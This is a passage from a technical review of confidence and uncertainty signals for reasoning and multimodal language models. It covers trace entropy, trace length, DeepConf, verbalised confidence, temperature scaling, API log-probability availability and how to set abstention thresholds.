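| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, HallusionBench | 129 | 0.662 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, POPE | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 | – |
| InternVL3-8B, POPE, answers with a trace | 17 | 0.602 | 0.608 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VQAv2, all | about 87 | 0.595 | 0.680 | – |
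| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VQAv2, free-form | about 34 | 0.467 | 0.733 | – |

The advantage is clearest in the Qwen model, where the answer had lost most of its signal. GLM's gain of 0.04 is based on only 35 errors and could be chance. InternVL3's gain is negligible. In the VQAv2 pilot, trace entropy did much better than answer entropy on free-form answers and slightly worse on numbers (0.676 against 0.682). The free-form score of 0.733 is based on 97 answers and has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.84, so the signal is real but its strength is uncertain.

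Singal also reports a pooled AUROC of 0.786 for trace entropy over POPE and HallusionBench. This is higher than the AUROC on either benchmark alone, so pooling inflated it. Pooling also pushed the AUROC for answer entropy below chance.

Trace entropy misses errors when the model's trace shows little uncertainty. On POPE, 11 of the 34 false "yes" answers followed traces with lower entropy than the median for correct "yes" answers.

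Trace length is even simpler and needs no probabilities. On POPE, the Qwen model wrote an average of 60 tokens before a correct "yes", 74 before a false one and 124 when it reasoned without reaching a usable answer. Length predicted errors of any kind better than trace entropy did on POPE (0.686 against 0.636) but worse on HallusionBench (0.630 against 0.768). Length and entropy correlate at 0.70 on POPE and 0.44 on HallusionBench, so some of entropy's predictive power may come from length. Singal didn't test how much trace entropy improves the predictions once length is known.

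Length thresholds also transfer badly between benchmarks, because harder questions get longer traces whether or not the answers are right. Singal set a threshold on POPE to reject the top 20% of answers and then applied it to HallusionBench. With the length threshold, the model answered only 23.2% of the questions, with 88.7% accuracy. With the trace entropy threshold, it answered 45.5%, with 91.0% accuracy.

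In selective answering on POPE, rejecting the longest traces raised the Thinking model's accuracy from 71.0% over all questions to 93.8% at 62.7% coverage. Most of this gain came from no longer counting missing answers as errors, which by itself raised accuracy to 91.1%. The Instruct model, answering directly and using answer entropy as the signal, reached 96.7% at almost the same coverage. As with consistency, a signal that helps a reasoning model may still be worse than the one already available from its non-reasoning counterpart.

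### Token confidence and DeepConf

A better-known way to use the probabilities in the trace is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed for text-only reasoning models. At each point in the trace, it takes the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ of the $k$ most likely next tokens and computes a token confidence:

$$C = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_k}{k}$$

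Higher values mean more confidence, although the minus sign makes this look like a measure of uncertainty. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others get very little, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The score doesn't depend on which token the model sampled.

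DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long, and scores the trace by its least confident window, by the average of its least confident 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. The idea is that an average over the whole trace could hide a local breakdown. The scores serve to choose between traces for the same question:

1. Sample many traces, for instance 512.
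2. Keep the most confident 10% or 90%.
3. Let the remaining traces vote on the answer, each weighted by its confidence.

An online version also saves tokens. It completes 16 traces to set a confidence threshold, cuts off any later trace whose window confidence falls below it, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

Compared with an ordinary majority vote, keeping only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, a maths competition. It raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT, which Fu and colleagues attribute to confident errors. Weighting the votes by average confidence without filtering barely changed accuracy. The online version cut GPT-OSS-120B's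 tokens on AIME 2025 by 84.7% with no loss of accuracy, though part of that saving comes from stopping once the answers agree, which doesn't require token confidence.

### Whether token confidence adds anything to length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) audited DeepConf on 8,000 traces, 16 for each of 500 maths problems, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small text-only reasoning model. The AUROC compares right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it.

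| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf, least confident window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts each trace's confidence score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other traces for the same problem. The part of the score that length did not predict ranked right and wrong traces no better than chance on either benchmark.

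DeepConf's score depends on trace length partly because it takes the minimum across windows. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest one will tend to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. Confidence stays high or low for long stretches, so averaging over 2,048 tokens suppresses this effect less than it would if confidence varied independently from token to token. Mallappa tested this explanation within single traces. As the portion of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its lowest window fell by an average of 0.74. Shuffling the same confidence values reduced the average fall to 0.15.

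DeepConf was redundant with trace length in this test, but that does not make it uninformative. When a model has difficulty with a problem, it may both write more and be less confident in each token, in which case controlling for length also removes some real evidence of difficulty. Length requires no extra computation, though, and it ranked traces at least as well as DeepConf in this test.

The audit covers only one model with 1.5 billion parameters and two fairly easy benchmarks, whereas DeepConf's reported gains come from models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems. Most GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, so the lowest window's confidence was the average for the whole trace. On MATH-500, only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and the 95% interval after removing the effect of length runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so a modest signal independent of length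 could exist there. Running the same test on the larger models would show whether their gains also come from preferring short traces.

The audit also compared ways of saving tokens. On MATH-500, with half the tokens of the full run, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, while the best rule for cutting off unconfident traces gave 88.4%.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace is right using only its sequence of token confidences. In tests mainly on the same 1.5B model, NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than a plain average of confidence over the final tokens, and the end of the trace carried the most information. Weighting votes by NeuralConf improved accuracy only slightly. On 300 test questions from each benchmark, accuracy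 rose from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU, a gain of about two questions at most on any benchmark.

NeuralConf may also have learned to use trace length. It receives the last 2,048 confidence values, padded when the trace is shorter, so short traces look different from long ones. Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong traces of at least 2,048 tokens, which need no padding. The network's internal representation still separated them better than the raw values did. This is some evidence for a signal beyond length, but they don't report the AUROC with the effect of length removed.

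Different estimates of confidence can also disagree about the same trace. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored traces by hidden states, by DeepConf's token confidence, and by agreement among continuations sampled from points along the trace. The table gives the average scores for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME problems and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

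| Questions | Accuracy | Hidden states | Token confidence | Sampled continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 62.8% | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| HLE | 6.3% | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |

Accuracy was ten times lower on HLE, yet all three estimates stayed above 0.65. Token confidence fell the most, although its absolute level means little because Gani and colleagues rescaled it to fit between 0 and 1. A model can evidently have high confidence in each step it writes, and write much the same step when resampled, while answering nearly every question wrong. These estimates cover only the steps of the trace, so they don't show whether agreement between final answers would also have stayed high.

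### Verbalised confidence

Verbalised confidence requires only the response text, so it is the easiest signal to get from a commercial model. Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how reasoning affects it.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six text-only reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of the same size, 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, assessed its confidence and then chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. The table shows three of the pairs on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which reasoning has little effect on accuracy.

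| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

The improvement in ECE can't come from accuracy here. The gain in ranking is substantial for GLM but small for the other two pairs.

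The count of 33 is probably slightly overstated. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode are different models, but their published results are identical in every column, so one set is presumably a copying error. This duplication affects the only pair that uses the same weights in both modes. The non-reasoning models also wrote a chain of thought before answering, so the study compares long, exploratory reasoning with short reasoning, rather than reasoning with direct answers.

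An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests why exploratory traces help. They had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, leaving only the parts that supported the final answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Stated confidence thus also becomes less reliable when a trace contains only arguments for one answer. Removing hedges such as "I think" instead raised ECE to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837, because the model then used mostly two confidence levels, which separated right from wrong answers well.

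Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, concluded that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. They tested two commercial models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions a model got wrong at every level, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of questions and metric. When every answer in a set is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. ECE on such a set doesn't show whether confidence in right answers rose by more, and Mei and colleagues report no measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Over all questions, deeper reasoning improved calibration on average. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points between low and high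 effort, and ECE fell by 5.5.

The two studies also differ in that one compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, while the other varies the amount of reasoning in models that always reason. Yoon and colleagues ran a test closer to the second when they made models continue past their natural stopping point, and calibration didn't reliably improve. Perhaps starting to explore alternatives helps, but extra effort beyond that doesn't.

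Two studies disagree somewhat about whether more reasoning improves calibration on factual recall. Mei and colleagues found that more effort barely raised accuracy on SimpleQA's obscure questions but clearly raised ECE. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at successive points on two easier factual datasets and found that calibration improved along the trace, even where accuracy hardly changed. The difference could be due to the difficulty of the questions or to the models, since o3-mini's overconfidence grew much more than Claude's. Nobody has run both designs on the same models and questions.

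Mei and colleagues also gave the finished trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence level. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, and it requires a second round of reasoning. Gani and colleagues studied the wording of the trace instead of a stated level, and found that training a model to reason didn't by itself bring the decisiveness of its language closer to their three internal estimates of confidence. This is compatible with the better calibration in the 32B models, because a model's wording can match its chance of being right without matching any particular internal signal.

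### Combining token and verbalised confidence

The studies by Yoon, Mei and their colleagues used only text. Dang and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with the answer probability in seven multimodal models, which gave a single option label with no reasoning trace. On three general benchmarks, MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, the answer probability had the higher AUROC in every model, often by a wide margin. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, the answer probability scored 0.90 and verbalised confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. On the harder MMMU-Pro, verbalised confidence had the higher AUROC in several open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it scored 0.72 against 0.57 for the answer probability.

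Since the two signals fail on different questions, Dang and colleagues combined them. For the chosen option, let $p$ be its answer probability and $s$ the confidence the model states. Their method computes five features: the log-odds of $p$, the log-odds of $s$, the log-odds of a measure of agreement between the two, the gap between the two most probable options, and the negative entropy over all options. The agreement measure is

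$$\kappa = \exp\left(-\frac{(p - s)^2}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly agreement falls off. A logistic regression turns the features $\phi_j$ into a probability of being correct:

$$\hat{q} = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \phi_j\right), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The weights come from questions with known answers, and none can be negative, so increasing a feature never lowers the confidence. This constraint is slightly odd for agreement, which is as high when both signals are 0.2 as when both are 0.9. A final step shifts $b$ until the average confidence equals the model's accuracy, without changing the ranking.

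The combination mainly improved calibration. On MMStar, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.217 for the better of its two signals to 0.077, while its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.729. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ECE fell from 0.123 to 0.087, and its AUROC from 0.683 to 0.674. Ranking improved in some cases, such as MiniCPM-V-2.6 on ConBench, where AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.746. The baselines were uncorrected signals, so rescaling the answer probability alone would probably have produced some of the improvement in ECE.

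It isn't clear that the method would work after a reasoning trace. Three of the five features come directly from the option probabilities and a fourth depends partly on them, so saturation would affect most of the inputs. A natural next test would be to replace those features with consistency or trace entropy.

The table compares the signals by the access they require, what they cost beyond generating one reasoned answer, and how they have failed.

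| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after the trace | Probabilities of the answer tokens | None | Saturation; ranking near chance for some models and tasks |
| Consistency | Answers only | Nine more traces for ten samples | Errors shared by all traces; weaker on pet breeds after reasoning; coarse for direct answers |
| Averaged log-probability of samples | Probabilities of the answer tokens | Nine more traces for ten samples | Ignores disagreement between answers |
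| Self-reported confidence | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One follow-up question, possibly with its own trace | Large differences between models and tasks; poor calibration |
| Trace entropy | Full next-token distributions over the trace | None | Quick, confident errors; overlaps with length |
| Trace length | Number of tokens in the trace | None | Thresholds don't transfer between tasks |
| DeepConf | Top token probabilities over the trace | None to score one trace; up to 511 more for voting | No information beyond length in a 1.5B model; confident errors |
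| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second round of reasoning to look for flaws | Overconfidence on hard questions; below chance in some multimodal models |
| Token and verbalised confidence combined | Option probabilities and text | A few tokens, plus labelled questions for fitting | Little gain in ranking; untested after a reasoning trace |

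## Using answer probabilities in practice

OpenAI and Google have largely stopped returning answer probabilities for their newest reasoning models.

### Which models return token probabilities

OpenAI's current models return token probabilities only when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra doesn't support log probabilities, and its November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention them. Users can therefore measure the probability of an answer given without reasoning from three of the GPT-6 models, but none of them provides the probability of an answer given after reasoning.

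Even with reasoning off, log probability results can be incomplete. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models at reasoning effort "none". They could get the log probability of the chosen token, but requesting two or more alternatives caused server errors in some models. Users need those alternatives to compute entropy or normalise over the answer options. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log probabilities came back empty when the output had to follow a fixed data format. These reports predate GPT-6, so a few test requests are worthwhile before building on the feature.

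OpenAI also offers the Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna, for questions with a limited set of answers. Given a yes/no question about a text or an image, it estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned 0.0. This figure is probably rounded, because an exact zero would be calibrated only if the model were never wrong in such cases.

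*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at Box, a document-storage company, who says that Box sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Box's evaluation covered 30 insurance certificates, which is too few to establish a low error rate. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

Google has also restricted access. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Gemini would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. But J_Kvt, in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them. That reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but another user got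 an error message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to repeat Licht's measurements on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

A user who runs an open-weight model can read the logits of every token, including those in the reasoning trace, and can cut the trace at any point. If a closed model returns only text, the user can only estimate confidence by checking whether repeated answers agree or by asking the model to state its confidence.

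### What rescaling can and can't repair

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfident probabilities. It divides every logit by the same constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(L(y;x)/T\right)}{\sum_{z}\exp\left(L(z;x)/T\right)}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on questions with known answers. Log probabilities work as well as logits here because, for any one question, the two differ by a constant that cancels in the softmax over the answer options.

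Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. Its first answer is right and has a logit difference of 5, and its second is wrong and has a difference of 7. The raw probabilities are 0.993 and 0.999. If answers in this range are right about 80% of the time, a temperature of 4 is a good correction because it lowers the probabilities to 0.78 and 0.85. These are reasonable on average, but the wrong answer still has the higher probability. Any positive temperature would keep this order because it divides both differences by the same number.

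The same limit applies to any correction that always maps a higher score to a higher probability. Platt scaling, for example, fits a slope and an offset instead of a single temperature. Dang and colleagues note that Platt scaling is equivalent to their combined method with the answer probability's log-odds as the only input.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose the top option on one question leads each of three rivals by 3.5 logits, while the top option on another leads one rival by 2 and the other two by 20. The first answer has the higher probability at $T = 1$ (0.92 against 0.88) but the lower probability at $T = 4$ (0.44 against 0.62), because a higher temperature gives more weight to the number of plausible rivals. This reordering can change AUROC slightly in either direction, but temperature scaling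 adds no information about which answers are right.

When a model's answer probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones no better than chance, rescaling can at best give every answer the model's average accuracy. This was the case for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista, where good rescaling would put nearly all the probabilities around 0.80 and bring the calibration error close to zero. A user who accepted only answers above 0.90 would then accept almost none. That is still better than using the raw probabilities, which would have let nearly every answer through.

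### Why a threshold doesn't carry over from direct answers

The temperatures that Ding and colleagues fitted for Qwen3.5-27B show how much the two kinds of answer can differ. The table applies these temperatures to a two-option question where the user wants at least a 90% chance of being right.

| | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| Raw probability that means a 90% chance | 0.972 | 0.99987 |
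| Chance of being right at a raw probability of 0.972 | 90% | 70% |

An answer-probability threshold of 0.972 works as intended on direct answers. If the user turns on reasoning but keeps the same threshold, the system will accept answers that have only a 70% chance of being right.

Fitting a new threshold solves this only if probabilities still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and if the software stores them precisely enough. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a probability of 0.99987 would round to exactly 1.

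The user would also need a separate threshold for each reasoning-effort setting, since Ding and colleagues found that the right temperature depends on how much the model thinks. A new task may need its own threshold too, as Singal found when moving a trace-length threshold from one benchmark to another.

### Where to read the probability

A user can read the answer probability from a separate direct answer, partway through the reasoning trace, or after the trace ends. These probabilities measure different things, and the difference matters most when reasoning changes the answer.

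The probability of a separate direct answer measures how strongly the model favors that answer before reasoning. Getting it takes only a token or two of output, plus processing the image. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return this probability in one request and a reasoned answer in another, even where the probability after a reasoning trace isn't available.

If the direct and reasoned answers differ, the direct probability is for an answer the system won't give. The user could look up the direct probability of the reasoned answer, but this will be low in exactly the cases where reasoning corrected a mistake. Suppose the two answers agree on 70 of 100 questions, and 63 of those are right. On the other 30, the reasoned answer is right 18 times and the direct answer 6 times, so reasoning raises accuracy from 69% to 81%. Accepting an answer only when the two agree gives 90% accuracy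 at 70% coverage. However, every accepted answer is then one the model would have given without reasoning, and the user loses all 18 reasoned answers that corrected a wrong direct answer.

A probability read before the trace ends applies to the trial answer, which is the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Kumaran and colleagues got a graded signal from Gemini by cutting its traces at 90% of their length. A user has to generate the whole trace to find the 90% point, then run the model again on the shortened version. This reading doesn't use the direct answer, but the trial answer can also differ from the final one. The user has to decide beforehand which of the two answers' probabilities to record and what to do when the answers disagree. A simple policy is to abstain whenever they disagree, though someone would have to test how many right answers that discards.

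After the trace, the probability measures how well the answer fits everything the model has written, including its own conclusion. This probability is the easiest to read from an open-weight model, and it stays high even when the direct answer was different. Suppose Qwen3.5-27B gives A directly with a raw probability of 0.90, then reasons and gives B with 0.99. The temperatures above lower these to 0.80 for A and 0.76 for B, so the reasoned answer has the lower adjusted probability despite its higher raw one.

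These corrected probabilities can't both be accurate, because they add up to 1.56 and at most one of A and B is right. The temperatures describe all questions on average, but a disagreement suggests that the question is hard. Users therefore need to know how often each answer is right when the two disagree in their own data. If the reasoned answer is right in 60% of those cases, 0.60 is a better estimate than either corrected probability, unless another signal helps distinguish the cases where it is right from those where it is wrong.

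### When to abstain, and when to skip reasoning

Singal's abstention rule for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rejects any output without a clear "yes" or "no", then rejects the 20% of remaining answers with the longest traces. It doesn't use the answer probability. The rule raised accuracy on POPE from 71.0% to 93.8% at 62.7% coverage. The table converts Singal's percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 questions and adds the Instruct model, which abstains when its answer entropy is high.

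| Model and rule | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, refuse unclear outputs | 710 | 69 | 221 | 91.1% |
| Thinking, also refuse longest traces | 588 | 39 | 373 | 93.8% |
| Instruct, answer everything | 874 | 126 | 0 | 87.4% |
| Instruct, refuse 20% | 753 | 47 | 200 | 94.1% |
| Instruct, refuse 37% | 609 | 21 | 370 | 96.7% |

Most of the Thinking model's gain comes from the first step. The second step removes 30 wrong answers but also 122 right ones. On HallusionBench, refusing unclear outputs raised accuracy from 67.2% to 76.9%, and refusing the longest traces raised it to 80.2% at 69.9% coverage.

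Raising the token limit can resolve some unclear outputs. On HallusionBench, 231 outputs were unclear with a limit of 512 tokens, and doubling the limit resolved 112 of them. Most of the rest contained no trace, so more tokens wouldn't have helped.

Singal treats the Instruct model as a reference point, not as an alternative for someone already using the Thinking model. But for anyone still choosing between the two, the Instruct model is clearly better on these questions. At 63.0% coverage, it makes about half as many errors as the Thinking model. At 80% coverage, it gives 165 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones than the Thinking model does under its full rule.

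On MathVista, by contrast, the Thinking model is the better choice. It got 80.3% right without abstaining, compared with 63.6% for the Instruct model's direct answers. If the Instruct model's scores for right and wrong answers were each normally distributed with equal spread, then with its implied AUROC of 0.67 it could reach 80% accuracy only by answering about a quarter of the questions. The Thinking model's answer probability is useless as a confidence signal, but its extra accuracy matters much more. A user who needs fewer errors can add consistency or another signal.

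A non-reasoning model is the better choice when the system can abstain and reasoning adds little accuracy, as in recognising objects or naming breeds. It is also cheaper and faster. When reasoning adds a lot of accuracy, the non-reasoning model's answer probability would have to be unusually informative to make up for its lower accuracy.

The two models can be combined by answering directly when the direct probability is high and reasoning only about the rest. In Singal's data, the Instruct model would have got about 121 of its 200 least certain answers right, or 60%. Sending those questions to the Thinking model would improve accuracy only if it got more of them right, and Singal doesn't report how many it did. The Thinking model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this because these questions are unusually hard for the Instruct model.

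Asking the model to apply the threshold itself is a poor substitute. In the test on noise patches, Qwen withheld most of its answers even though they were usually right.

### A medical example

A doctor who relies on a model's confident but wrong reading of a scan may skip a test the patient needs. Byun and colleagues found overconfidence in models of every size they tested and tried several ways of correcting it. They mainly corrected scores based on agreement between samples and on verbalised confidence, so their study is more useful for correcting a score than for interpreting token probabilities.

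Platt scaling greatly improved calibration. For verbalised confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it lowered average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions (such as yes/no) and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. The remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with bins that each hold the same number of answers, a method Byun and colleagues consider more reliable for overconfident models. AUROC didn't change, as expected.

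To improve the ranking, they added a measure of whether the answer depends on the image. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one. The method groups answers with the same meaning and computes a score $h$ that is higher when the model is more likely to be making something up. A logistic regression then combines $h$ with the original confidence $c$:

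$$s = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

In all 160 fits, $b$ was zero or negative, so a high $h$ never raised the confidence. The table shows the AUROC before and after adding $h$.

| Model | Closed, agreement | Closed, verbalised | Open, agreement | Open, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.551 → 0.639 | 0.600 → 0.608 | 0.643 → 0.750 | 0.710 → 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.663 → 0.677 | 0.522 → 0.545 | 0.764 → 0.789 | 0.614 → 0.742 |
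| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.598 → 0.597 | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.706 → 0.725 | 0.603 → 0.703 |

Averaged over all eight models, AUROC rose by 0.053, and by 0.073 on open questions. On closed questions, which asked for short yes/no answers about scans, the gains were small or absent in several cases. For these questions, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits worked better than $h$. It raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B, without the 20 extra generations.

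The extra generations add 48 output tokens per closed question and 162 per open one, compared with about 1,450 for ten step-by-step answers. Token counts understate the computation somewhat, because the model also processes two versions of the image, but the generations can run in parallel. Fitting the correction on 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and the results levelled off at around 100 to 200. The fitted weights also carried over fairly well between the three datasets, though all three consist largely of radiology questions.

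An AUROC of 0.75 is still modest for medical use. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. With an AUROC of 0.75, it would have to limit itself to about one question in nine to get 90% of its answers right. With an AUROC of 0.64, it could answer almost none. Calibration is useful even then, because the user can see that very few answers are safe to accept.

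### Checks to run on your own data

Finding a threshold that works for a particular model, prompt and set of images requires a sample of real questions with known answers, because the threshold can't be determined from any of these results. The mix of questions in the sample needs to roughly match what the system will receive.

1. Run every question both directly and with reasoning, and save the answers, the log probabilities where available, and the trace lengths. Count outputs without a usable answer separately from wrong answers.
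2. Compute the AUROC for each confidence signal before rescaling anything. Do this separately for "yes" and "no" answers and for each kind of question, since pooling can create or hide a signal. With 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so small differences between signals mean little.
3. Look at the questions where the direct and reasoned answers differ, and record how often each is right.
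4. If a signal ranks answers well enough to be useful, fit the temperature and the threshold on one part of the sample, separately for direct and reasoned answers.
5. Measure coverage and the error rate on the other part. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a user needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. If the system accepts half of all questions, that means at least 118 questions in this part alone.
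6. Compare the result with a non-reasoning model at the same coverage.

These checks need repeating whenever the model, the prompt or the source of the images changes. The provider can also change the system. For example, in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The bug had degraded the models' image understanding, and OpenAI recommended that developers who use image inputs rerun their evaluations.
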